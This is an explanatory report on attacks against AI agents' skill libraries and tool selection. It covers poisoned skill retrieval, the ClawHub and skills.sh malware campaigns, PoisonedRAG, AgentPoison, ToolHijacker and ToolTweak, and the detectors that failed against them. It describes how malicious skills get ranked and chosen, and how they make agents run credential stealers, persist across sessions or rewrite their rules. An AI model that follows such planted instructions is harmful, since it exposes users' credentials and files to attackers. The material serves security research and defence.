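# Attacks on agent skill libraries and on the retrieval step that loads unsafe skills

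## How an agent finds a stored skill and loads it

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file system, web browser or command line, to work through a task in several steps without a person directing each one. Many agents now also use skills, which are stored procedures that tell the model how to do a particular kind of job, such as filling in a PDF form or deploying a website. The skills an agent can search make up its skill library. Some come from the user's company, some come from registries, which are public sites where anyone can find and install skills, and the agent writes some itself. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of agent skills, reports that one registry, ClawHub, passed 10,700 skills within weeks of its launch (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

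No model can read a library of that size before each task, so a search step picks a few candidates. Anyone who can influence that step, or the library itself, can add instructions to what the model reads, even when the user's request is ordinary. The user is often the victim of such an attack, rather than the attacker, as is normally the case in a jailbreak.

### What is in the folder

The most common format comes from the AI company Anthropic, which described it in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published it as an open standard that December. A skill in this format is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires a short header with two fields, a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. The description should state what the skill does and when to use it, with keywords that help an agent recognise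 a relevant task. Optional fields include the licence and, experimentally, a list of tools that the skill may use without needing approval each time.

The body follows the header and contains the instructions. The standard does not restrict the body's form. The folder can also hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents for it to consult, and templates or data files.

Jiang and colleagues define a skill more abstractly, in a way that also covers other formats. Their definition has four parts: a condition that determines when the skill applies, a policy that produces the actions, a condition that determines when the skill is finished, and an interface through which an agent can call it. A tool, by contrast, performs a single operation, and a plan is discarded after one task. In a SKILL.md file, the description largely serves as the first condition. The skill's publisher writes that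 description, so an agent judges whether the skill suits a task largely by what the publisher says about it.

Agents load skills in stages, which Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. An agent starts with only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). It reads a skill's body, which should stay under 5,000 tokens, after deciding to use the skill, and it opens the other files when the task calls for them. Fifty installed skills therefore use about 5,000 tokens at startup, while loading them in full could use 250,000.

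Retrieving a few skills uses far fewer tokens than putting the whole library in the prompt. Zeng, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Group of Skills*, compared ways of giving agents access to a library of 2,000 skills. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent running GPT-5.4 used about 18,500 input tokens per task with no skills and 2.95 million with the whole library in its prompt. The whole library raised its score from 83.6 to 92.5, but a plain similarity search that returned a few skills reached the same score with about 38,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, exposing the whole library lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 44.9%.

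### One request, from question to action

In Anthropic's example of the simplest case, a user asks for help with a PDF form. The model has the names and descriptions of the installed skills in its context (the text it is working from). It selects the PDF skill as relevant and runs a command to read that skill's SKILL.md. The file mentions a second document about filling in forms, so the model opens that too before doing the task. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the fields from a form, and the model can run the script without reading its code. This saves tokens, but it also means that a stranger's code can run on the user's machine without any person or model having looked at it.

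In this example, the model picks from the complete list of descriptions without using a search engine. The coding agents Claude Code and Cursor work the same way, according to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*. This approach stops working for very large libraries, since the names and descriptions of 80,000 skills would come to roughly 8 million tokens. *Skill Is Not Document* (2026), a study of skill retrieval, treats a separate routing layer as necessary for large libraries.

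With that layer in place, a request passes through four stages:

1. Routing. A component called the router, or retriever, compares the request with every skill in the library and returns a shortlist.
2. Selection. The model reads the candidates' names and descriptions and chooses one.
3. Loading. The chosen skill's full instructions enter the model's context.
4. Execution. The model follows the instructions, calling tools and running scripts as it goes.

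Each stage depends on the one before. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) points out that the model selects a skill almost entirely from descriptive text, since it has not observed any of the candidates running. *SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent has little chance to recover once the router has given it the wrong shortlist.

In real systems, the stages overlap. Zeng and colleagues' method places the text of up to four retrieved skills directly in the agent's context, along with notes on which to use first, so routing and loading become nearly a single step. This removes a point at which the model could have rejected a bad skill.

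### How the router scores a skill

The oldest approach is keyword matching. BM25, the standard formula, scores each document by the words it shares with the query, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and adjusts for document length. It works well only when the user and the skill's author use the same vocabulary.

Embeddings address that problem. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The router computes the list for every skill in advance. When a request arrives, it computes one more list and compares it with the stored ones, most often by cosine similarity:

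cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (‖q‖ ‖s‖)

Here q is the list of numbers for the query and s is the list for the skill. The dot product q · s multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖q‖ and ‖s‖ are the lengths of the lists when treated as arrows in space. Dividing by these lengths makes the formula measure only how closely the arrows point in the same direction. A value of 1 means they point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles, which counts as no similarity.

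Reranking adds a slower pass that compares the query with each candidate skill more closely. An embedding model processes the query and the skill separately, so the skills can be embedded in advance. A reranker processes the query and one candidate together and scores the pair. This takes too much computation for 80,000 skills but little for 20, so a common design uses embeddings to pick a shortlist and a reranker to order it.

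Zheng and colleagues measured how much each of these contributes, using 75 expert-checked tasks and a pool of about 80,000 skills. They reported Hit@1, where Hit@k is the share of tasks for which a given skill appears among the router's first k results. Most of the tasks needed more than one skill, and the test counted a hit if any of the required ones ranked first. BM25 reached 31.4%. The best off-the-shelf embedding model reached 64.0%, and adding a reranker raised that to 68.0%. The group's own system, which retrieves 20 candidates with a small embedding model trained for the purpose and then reranks them, reached 74.0%.

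The study also found that the router needs the whole file. When the router could use only names and descriptions, the pipeline's score fell from 68.0% to 24.0%. This is a good reason to let routers read the body of each skill, but the text that decides a skill's rank can then be in a part of the file that the model does not read when it selects a skill. An attacker can therefore use the entire body to influence the ranking, as well as the 1,024-character description.

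Public registries can rank skills by more than embedding similarity. ClawHub also uses word matching and download counts, according to *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026), a study of attacks on that registry.

Zhang and colleagues examined 138,133 public SKILL.md files and found that 67.0% had at least one defect in the text that routers depend on, most often a description that didn't explain when to use the skill. In a BM25 test over 20,000 of the files, using queries drawn from the skills' own metadata, skills without such defects ranked first 88.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for skills with them. A malicious skill with a proper description probably has a small advantage over many competing skills, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

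### A worked example, and what the score leaves out

Suppose a user asks an agent to transcribe a recorded interview with timestamps, and the library holds three skills that might fit. In this simplified example, each embedding has two numbers instead of thousands, and the query's embedding is (1, 0).

| Skill | Embedding | Cosine with the query | Safe to use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: transcribes audio, and also contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger | (0.90, 0.44) | 0.9 | No |
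| B: transcribes audio | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.8 | Yes |
| C: aligns existing subtitles with a video | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.6 | Yes |

All three skill embeddings have a length of about 1, so each cosine is the first number in its pair. The router ranks A first, B second and C third. If it returns one result, the model gets only the unsafe skill.

The router worked as designed, since skill A is the closest match to the request. The formula measures how closely the query resembles the skill's text and doesn't account for whether the skill would hurt the user. If the router embeds the whole file, the hostile instruction will shift A's embedding slightly, but only because the instruction concerns a different topic (files, not audio). An equally long harmless passage about files would have much the same effect.

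A designer could add the missing term by subtracting 0.2 from the score of every skill known to be harmful, which would drop A to 0.7, below B. But someone must first know which skills are harmful before the search runs, and that is a separate and much harder problem. A reranker does not solve that problem. Zheng and colleagues trained theirs on lists of candidates labelled relevant or not relevant, so it learned to judge relevance more finely, and a well-made poisoned skill would still count as relevant.

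More elaborate scores also fail to account for harm. The method of Zeng and colleagues weighs eight kinds of evidence, including relevance, coverage of the task's stated requirements, redundancy and length, but none concerns harm. The closest is a check that excludes skills flagged as unsuited to the task. It relies on explicit cues in the request and in the skills' own text, which an attacker has no reason to supply. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not itself filter unsafe skills" and can amplify any already in the library. They recommend pairing it with curation of the library, policy checks and monitoring.

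### How an unsafe skill gets into the context

This report distinguishes four terms that writers sometimes use interchangeably. A jailbreak is user input meant to make a model give help it would normally refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect the model from the user's task. A poisoned skill appears to serve the user but contains instructions or code that serve an attacker. A harmful skill has an openly stated purpose that is harmful or easily misused, such as fraud or breaking into computer systems.

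Jiang and colleagues class the hidden instructions in a poisoned natural-language skill as a form of prompt injection, which seems right. But an agent can at least try to treat an injected web page as information and ignore any commands in it, whereas a skill consists of commands that the agent loads in order to follow.

Unsafe skills reach the model by three different routes.

An attacker can publish a poisoned skill and get it ranked highly in search results. Jiang and colleagues call this poisoned skill retrieval and compare it to manipulating web search rankings. They define it as crafting a skill's metadata so that the search step returns a malicious skill for benign queries. This definition is a little narrow now that some routers read entire files, because the attacker can then craft the body as well. Jiang and colleagues list the malicious payload as a separate threat, which is useful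 because getting a skill found and getting its instructions obeyed take different techniques. Badhe and Tiwari further distinguish retrieval attacks, which raise the chance that a malicious skill enters the candidate set, from selection attacks, which try to make the model choose a malicious skill already in the set, for instance with invented ratings.

The router can also return an unsafe skill when nobody has manipulated the search. It selects the stored skill that most closely matches the request, so if the library contains a harmful skill, a request that matches it will retrieve it. The user may have bad intentions, or may have worded an innocent request in a way that happens to match the harmful skill. Defences that look for manipulated rankings will not detect these cases.

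The remaining route is through self-evolving agents, which turn their past interactions into new skills without human review. Voyager, an early example that plays Minecraft, writes a program to solve a new task, checks that it works in the game, and stores it under a plain-language description for later use. If an attacker can tamper with the experience such an agent learns from, the agent may write the unsafe skill itself. Checking publishers does not help, because no outside publisher is involved. Deleting the tampered records may not help much either. *SkillJack* (2026), a study of this route, found that most attacks that had worked through skills derived from such records still worked after the records were deleted. The route is likely to become more common, as Anthropic hopes to let agents create, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

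### The chain from retrieval to harm

A skill that ranks first has not yet done anything. For one unsafe skill and one task, harm requires three things in turn, and the probabilities multiply:

P(harm) = P(retrieved) × P(selected, given retrieved) × P(carried out, given selected)

As an invented example, suppose a poisoned skill reaches the shortlist for 10% of the tasks it targets, the model picks it from the shortlist half the time, and the model carries out the hidden instruction in 80% of the runs where it picks the skill. Then P(harm) is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%. A researcher who gives the agent the same skill directly will report 80%. Both numbers are correct, and papers might report either one as an "attack success rate", the share of trials in which an attack reaches its goal.

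Published studies measure different steps of an attack. *SkillHarm* (2026), a benchmark of skill-based attacks, builds part of its test set only from skill files that agents had used in at least 30% of ordinary runs. This is a sensible way to study what happens after an agent opens a tampered file, but it doesn't test whether an agent would open an unknown skill in the first place. *Surviving the Router* (2026) focuses on that question. It criticizes earlier work for assuming that the agent always executes the poisoned skill, and reports that agents rarely retrieve the poisoned skills from existing attacks when those skills compete with benign ones.

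The same obstacle applies to ordinary skills. *Skill++* (2026), a study of routing for agents that keep acquiring skills, found that most failed requests had lost a skill they needed before the reranking stage. Training the retriever raised the share of requests whose 50 candidates included every required skill from 77.8% to 91.8%, but the selector still missed a required skill in about a quarter of cases. Retrieval and selection can fail independently, so a high success rate for one is little evidence of success at the other.

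The values in the formula also depend on the agent's design. If the model sees the description of every installed skill, P(retrieved) is 1 once the user installs a poisoned skill, so the attacker's main problem is getting it installed. If the system loads the top results straight into the context, the model doesn't choose among them, and the selection term is close to 1. The formula covers only a single skill. An attacker who publishes ten variants gets ten chances at the shortlist, although the variants compete with one another for places.

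## Malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh

In late January 2026, attackers began uploading malicious skills to ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that people connect to their email, calendars and files. According to OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot Skills Ganked Your Crypto*, they published 28 between January 27 and 29 and another 386 between January 31 and February 2. All of them used the same attacker-run server, so one group was probably behind them. On February 2, *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported that VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills in a few days.

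### ClawHavoc

*ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit by the security company Koi, covered every skill then on ClawHub and found that 341 of 2,857 were malicious. Koi used an OpenClaw bot to help examine the skills, and a human researcher validated each finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign, which got its name from the audit.

A typical ClawHavoc skill offers something ordinary, such as summarising YouTube videos, and has professional-looking documentation. Its prerequisites section lists another program to install first, and that program is malware. The Windows version logs keystrokes. The macOS version appears to be Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. The trick can work on either the user or an agent with permission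 to run commands.

Koi sorted the campaign's skills by disguise, though its category counts add up to 345 instead of 335. It listed 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 51 finance and social media tools, and 34 bots for the prediction market Polymarket. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, so a user who mistyped the name could install malware. Many were near-copies of each other. More than two dozen were named "youtube-summarize" followed by a random suffix.

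By February 16, ClawHub had almost quadrupled in size and Koi had raised its count of malicious skills to 824. The newer ones posed as PDF tools, coding agents and security scanners, among other things.

It is much less clear how many people these skills reached. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that a lookalike of ClawHub's command-line tool had nearly 100 installs while it was still online. If that was typical, the campaign depended on having hundreds of skills rather than on any one becoming popular.

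### Two accounts behind most of the known cases

For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills that attackers had put on ClawHub. They started with skills named in public security reports, searched for others by the same accounts, and recovered deleted ones from version histories. Two researchers then checked each skill by hand.

Of the 703 skills, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite. The skills came from 50 accounts, two of which contributed 569 (81%). About a third of the skills targeted cryptocurrency.

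The collection method favours large campaigns, because security companies tend to write about the biggest ones and searching the same accounts then finds more skills from those campaigns. The 86.3% is therefore a good description of the attacks researchers have caught, but it doesn't measure what share of ClawHub is malicious. Malicious skills that nobody has caught could look quite different.

Twelve of the 703 skills targeted the agent more than the computer it runs on, a kind of attack with no equivalent in ordinary malicious software packages. One made the agent fetch and run the attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. Others rewrote the agent's stated purpose or its rules about which instructions to follow.

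Guo and colleagues worried that detection tools would score well just by recognising the most common trick, so they had a language model write more malicious skills covering a wider range of attacks. They ran each one with an agent in a sandbox and kept 3,214. Not all of these attacks work, because for attacks made only of instructions, they also kept samples that the test agent noticed and refused. VirusTotal detected 87.9% of the 703 real skills but only 21.6% of the full set of 3,944, which also included the generated skills and 27 samples from the tools' own test suites. Among the real skills, it detected 99.3% of those that delivered malware and 3 of the 33 that mainly stole credentials.

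### How common malicious skills are

Estimates of the share of public skills that are malicious range from well under 1% to about 17%. The highest comes from the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42.

Three other studies help to explain the range:

- Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, scanned ClawHub, including skills it had since removed, and the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. This was the security company Snyk's audit.
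- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkills*, ran their own detector on seven registries and reviewed every skill it flagged.
- *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) covers two registries that index skills on the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers collected their data in January, at the latest just as the ClawHub uploads were starting.

| Study | Data from (2026) | Skills examined | What the study counted | Number | Share |
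| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koi | Early February | 2,857 | Validated as malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi | February 16 | Over 10,700 | Malicious | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 3 | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious so far | 76 | 1.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February 3 | 3,984 | At least one critical security issue | 534 | 13.4% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | January | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious | 157 | 0.16% |
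| Wang and colleagues | March | 150,108 | Flagged by the detector | 620 | 0.41% |
| Wang and colleagues | March | 150,108 | Confirmed malicious | 400 | 0.27% |

The detector flagged 620 of 150,108 skills as malicious, but manual review confirmed only 400. Many of the other 220 were harmless skills that did risky-looking things, such as installing software from a remote server.

Reported rates differ partly because studies sample different registries. Using the same method on both, Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 malicious skills among 37,858 ClawHub entries (0.6%) and 7 among 30,789 on skills.sh (0.02%). These shares are approximate because the totals include duplicates, but the ClawHub rate is more than 25 times the skills.sh rate. A study that pools seven registries will naturally report a lower rate than one of ClawHub alone.

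The audit's date matters at least as much, because Koi audited a small registry at the peak of a burst of uploads. If all 341 of those skills had stayed online and nobody had added another, ClawHub's growth to about 38,000 entries would have cut the rate from 11.9% to 0.9%. By the March study, Koi had also given ClawHub a list of skills to remove, and ClawHub was scanning skills itself.

Neither explanation accounts for the gap between Koi's 11.9% and the Snyk audit's 1.9%, since both groups examined mostly the same registry within days of each other. The gap probably arose because the Snyk team, as it acknowledges, ran out of time to review everything its scanner had flagged, so its count of 76 is a minimum. The team found a critical issue in 13.4% of skills, which is close to Koi's rate, though the two groups may not have found the same skills.

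The Snyk audit also found less serious issues in 1,467 skills, including careless password handling and other risky habits that a well-meaning developer might have. Wang and colleagues cite this number as 1,467 "malicious payloads", about 19 times the number the audit confirmed.

Automated scanners disagree about which skills to flag, so they don't settle which skills are malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Rivera, Appel and Paz) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Any two scanners both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged, and only 0.69% of all the skills were flagged by all three. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) studied 26,502 ClawHub skills and measured risk by the platform's own warnings, but many records were incomplete.

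False alarms can outnumber correct warnings when malicious skills are rare. Among the tools built specifically to check skills, the most sensitive in Guo and colleagues' tests caught 98.4% of malicious skills but also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless ones (23.4%). In a registry of 10,000 skills where 1% are malicious, the tool would flag about 98 of the 100 malicious skills and about 2,300 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. The harmless skills in the test were ClawHub's most downloaded, which may make them harder to clear than average, but even a much lower false-alarm rate would leave most warnings false.

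The unit of counting affects the result too. The Snyk audit counted a malicious skill again each time someone republished it under a new name or account, and Koi's 341 skills came from only four groups of attacks. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports a count by the security company Acronis but not how many skills Acronis checked, so the count does not give a rate. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) is part of a series whose October instalment on naming analysed 35,878 submitted skills, and skills submitted to a scanner may not resemble those in a registry.

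Probably less than 1% of the skills in a large public registry in March were malicious. The true share is likely somewhat higher than the 0.27% that Wang and colleagues confirmed, because their detector sometimes missed skills that directed users to an outside download, as ClawHavoc did. But users don't pick skills at random, so a rate that counts every skill equally can obscure the ones that matter most.

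### The campaign on skills.sh

Skills.sh had by far the lowest rate in the March study. Four months later, it hosted a credential-stealing campaign whose skills reached a combined install count of 1.7 million. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces how the campaign ran from one GitHub account.

On July 2, the account's owner set up a GitHub organisation with a name very close to that of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied all of Paperclip's public code, including its skills. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by July 5. They were still harmless, and one already showed 2,264 installs. On July 11, the attacker changed the skills' setup guide so that an agent following it would download and run a program that steals credentials. The program looked for files in more than 100 places, including cloud accounts, databases and the keys developers use to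 log in to servers.

That same day, the leading skill was eighth on the site's 24-hour trending list with 7,800 installs, and six skills in the family had 46,600 installs in total. The skills kept trending through July. Zenity Labs noticed them on August 1, and the companies behind skills.sh and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

The 1.7 million figure is a count of installs, not victims. It adds up the installs of many related skills that shared a repository and often referred to one another, so a user who installed several would be counted several times. An install also doesn't mean that the agent ever opened the setup guide. In its own tests, Zenity Labs saw the program collect credentials, but it does not know how many people had credentials stolen.

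The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Defenders spotted one within an hour and the other within two hours, while the malicious skills stayed up for about three weeks. The difference isn't surprising, because PyPI's defenders have had years of attacks to learn from and the skill registries had been popular for only a few months.

In a separate announcement, Zenity (2026) reported dozens more malicious skills, including one that went undetected for several months, gained over 250,000 installs and entered a major registry's top 150. Zenity launched a skill-scanning service the same day, and Koi and Snyk also promoted scanning tools alongside their findings. All three had a commercial reason to make the problem look large, though the platforms' removals support the basic account of the skills.sh campaign.

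### What the attackers did to be found

The attackers used names and topics that people were already looking for. ClawHavoc's operators chose popular subjects and uploaded many copies for each, and the skills.sh attacker borrowed a known product's name. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes a later campaign that used copies of well-known skills with words such as "improved" added. One of the campaign's infected skills was still in a public directory after passing three automated security checks.

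Install counts also helped, because skills.sh ranks skills by how much people use them, as Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) note in *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills*. A skill that gains installs becomes easier to find, which can bring it more installs. Since the Paperclip copies started out harmless, they could accumulate installs before they became dangerous, and they kept their install counts when their content changed.

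Some of the installs may not have been genuine, and Zenity Labs does not establish where the early ones came from. A count of 2,264 for a three-day-old copy looks suspicious, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had warned in February that attackers can inflate download counts. ClawHub's search also uses download counts, so inflated counts are a concern there too.

None of these methods requires any knowledge of embeddings. An exact copy of a popular skill has the same embedding as the original, so it gets the same similarity score for every query. The attacker benefits from the original author's well-written text, and which copy a user sees can then depend on popularity or the order of results.

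Koi, Zenity Labs, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues document no campaign in which attackers tuned a skill's text against an embedding model, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it. Their investigations focused mainly on what the skills did after installation. The Snyk audit's categories cover malicious code, hidden instructions and unsafe downloads, but not text written to raise a skill's rank. Guo and colleagues likewise classify skills by their harmful behaviour and its location in the files. A description tuned to match many queries could look like ordinary marketing, and a reviewer who had already found malware in the skill would have little reason to examine the description further.

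In most of these incidents, a person, or an agent acting for one, also searched a public registry and installed a skill, which happens before a router searches. The reports don't show how often an agent found one of these skills by itself, so we can't tell from them how likely a router choosing from thousands of skills would have been to select the malicious ones.

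## ToolHijacker and earlier attacks on tool selection

Before skills became common, researchers measured how often a router and a model pick malicious tools. An agent with thousands of tools finds one in much the same way as it finds a skill. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToolHijacker, an attack on this process. It treats getting a malicious tool retrieved and getting it chosen as separate problems, an idea from earlier work on poisoned documents.

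### Poisoned documents and memories

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a database for texts relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker could pick a question and a wrong answer, then plant texts in the database that made the model give that answer. In one example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the attacker's answer is Tim Cook.

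A planted text's embedding must be close enough to the question's for the retriever to return it, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it. A text that only repeats the question would match it almost perfectly but contain no answer, so Zou and colleagues wrote each text in two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to produce the attacker's answer. They planted five texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from one standard dataset. A later attack, described in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), needs only one planted text per question.

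AgentPoison, a 2024 attack by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, targets agents' actions as well as their answers. It plants records in the memory or knowledge base that an agent consults before acting. When a request contains the attacker's trigger phrase, the agent retrieves those records and follows their example. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, with less than 0.1% of the stored records poisoned. AgentPoison requires someone to get the trigger into the request, whereas ToolHijacker works on ordinary requests.

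### Two objectives for one description

Each tool in a library has a name, a description and technical details about how to call it. In ToolHijacker, an attacker chooses a target task, such as checking the weather, and publishes a malicious tool on a public platform. The attacker wants agents to pick this tool whenever a user asks for that task, however the user words the request.

ToolHijacker's attack is harder than PoisonedRAG's because the attacker doesn't know the exact wording of the user's request, whereas PoisonedRAG's attacker knows the exact question. The model also picks only one tool, so a single malicious description has to beat every competing one, while in PoisonedRAG several planted texts can support the same false answer.

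Shi and colleagues measured the two stages like this:

Attack hit rate = requests for which the router returns the malicious tool ÷ all test requests

Attack success rate = requests for which the model chooses the malicious tool ÷ all test requests

The model can choose only from the shortlist, so the success rate can't be higher than the hit rate. Dividing the success rate by the hit rate gives the chance that the model chooses the tool once it is on the shortlist.

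Searching directly for a description with a high success rate is difficult because most small changes to the wording don't change which tool the model picks. Shi and colleagues therefore split the description in two. The first part describes what the tool does in language close to what users are likely to ask, which raises its similarity score. The second part is meant to make the model choose the tool over others on the shortlist. They tried two ways of writing the text. In one, a language model wrote and revised ordinary sentences. In the other, they replaced individual tokens using gradients, which estimate how a change to the text would affect a model's output.

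ToolHijacker assumes the attacker has "no-box" access, which means knowing only the target task and the platform's public format for listing tools. The attacker cannot see the other tools in the library, the shortlist or its length, and cannot inspect the router or the model or send test requests to either. The attacker therefore builds a substitute system with different tools, a different model and invented requests, and hopes that a tool description that works there will also work on the real system.

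Zou and colleagues' black-box setting had already denied the attacker almost all of the same access, so this is less new than the term suggests. ToolHijacker's more important advance is that one tool description works for many wordings of a request.

### How often the attack worked

Shi and colleagues tested ToolHijacker on two tool libraries. MetaTool has 199 tools that were originally ChatGPT plugins, and ToolBench has 9,650 tools from a commercial marketplace. They chose ten target tasks for each library, wrote each task in 100 different ways, and added one malicious tool per task. The router returned a shortlist of five tools for each request, and they tested eight models separately on choosing from it.

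| Library | How the researchers produced the text | Attack hit rate | Attack success rate, GPT-4o | Range of success rates across eight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaTool | Language model | 99.9% | 96.7% | 85.4–99.6% |
| MetaTool | Gradients | 100% | 92.2% | 82.6–100% |
| ToolBench | Language model | 96.1% | 88.2% | 77.7–93.6% |
| ToolBench | Gradients | 97.8% | 83.9% | 74.3–96.6% |

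In the larger library, the attack failed more often at selection than at retrieval. With text from the language model, the router left the malicious tool off the shortlist for 3.9% of requests, and GPT-4o chose another tool for a further 7.9%. When the malicious tool was on the shortlist, GPT-4o chose it about 92% of the time.

Older attacks did much worse against the same model. Five handwritten prompt injections, which mostly order the model to pick the tool, succeeded on 1.2% to 28.2% of requests. Shi and colleagues attribute this mainly to retrieval, since a command to pick a tool doesn't resemble a user's request, such as a question about the weather. PoisonedRAG, adapted to tools, reached 39.3% on MetaTool and 58.3% on ToolBench.

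The clearest evidence for splitting the problem comes from testing each part of the description alone on one MetaTool task with GPT-4o. When the language model wrote the text, the retrieval part alone put the tool on every shortlist, but GPT-4o chose it for only 5% of requests. The selection part alone put the tool on the shortlist for 65% of requests, and GPT-4o chose it for 63%, almost every time it appeared. With both parts, the tool made every shortlist and GPT-4o chose it for 99% of requests.

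The 5% result also suggests that a new tool with a plain, relevant description might do worse against established competitors than the 20% expected from picking at random from a shortlist of five. The high success rates therefore seem to come largely from the persuasive text, although this result is from only one task.

The division between the parts is less clear when the text is produced with gradients. The selection part alone put the tool on the shortlist for 99% of requests, because it had come to include information about the task, but GPT-4o chose the tool for only 16%. The selection part seems to need the plain description beside it for the model to choose the tool.

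On the same task, the malicious tool reached the shortlist every time with all four routers tested. When the shortlist held only one tool, the hit rate fell to 89% for text from the language model. The success rate was also 89%, since the model had no other tool to choose. The attack barely affected requests for the other nine tasks, so an operator might not notice a problem in the system as a whole.

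All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and agents now use much newer ones. Newer models might be more likely to reject a tool with a self-promoting description, but they might also follow descriptions more closely, so these success rates are a poor guide to current systems. The target system also had no reranker. The attack counted as a success if the model chose the tool, whether or not the tool would then do any damage.

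### Defences against ToolHijacker

Two of the defences that Shi and colleagues tested retrain the model. StruQ trains it to follow instructions only from a trusted part of its input and to treat the rest as data. SecAlign trains it to prefer safe responses when its input contains injected commands. ToolHijacker still succeeded on 90.8% to 99.6% of requests against StruQ and 84.6% to 97.5% against SecAlign.

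These defences were a poor fit for the problem because a model is supposed to consider tool descriptions when it chooses a tool. An exaggerated description can therefore influence the choice without giving any order, even if the model treats the description as data.

Four other defences try to detect malicious descriptions:

- Known-answer detection gives a model a simple task along with the suspect text and checks whether the text distracts the model from the task. It missed every malicious description.
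- DataSentinel, a trained version of the same idea, missed all the descriptions written by the language model and 90% of those produced with gradients.
- Perplexity detection looks for text that a language model finds unusually hard to predict. It also missed all the descriptions written by the language model, and 80% to 90% of the others.
- A version that checks perplexity in short stretches of text did best, but it still missed every description written by the language model and 50% to 80% of those produced with gradients.

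Each rate comes from only ten malicious descriptions per library, so one more detection would change it by ten percentage points. The pattern is fairly convincing, though, because no detector caught any of the descriptions written by the language model. Those descriptions read like normal product copy and contain no stray commands or garbled words. In a very small study, six people who checked tool lists by hand also missed at least 71% of the malicious tools.

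Shi and colleagues did not test controls on who can add a tool to the library. An agent that can search only approved tools would not see the malicious tool unless that tool had passed the approval process.

### ToolTweak and persuasive descriptions

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies selection alone. There is no router, because the agent's model sees all five competing tools for every request. The attacker is a legitimate company that wants agents to use its tool more often than its rivals' tools. It has a language model repeatedly rewrite the tool's name and description, and keeps the version that agents choose most often.

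This attacker knows much more than ToolHijacker's, including the competing tools, a sample of user requests and how often agents choose each tool. The attack still reached a selection rate of around 60% when the attacker knew neither the requests nor the competing tools, compared with around 80% with full knowledge.

Sneh and colleagues tested ten tasks, each with five suitable tools. They compared ToolTweak with adding fixed advertising text to the end of a tool's original description. The text claimed that the tool was highly effective and widely trusted.

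| Model | Original description | ToolTweak | Fixed advertising text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The fixed text beat ToolTweak on five of the six models, so an attacker may not need an elaborate method once a tool is on the shortlist. The ToolTweak scores are the best of several rounds, which probably makes the method look slightly better than it is. Most of these models are small or inexpensive and date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for stronger models.

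A tool's name, like its description, can affect how often the tool is selected. In one test, two tools were identical except that one's name ended in "1" and the other's in "2", yet their selection rates were very different.

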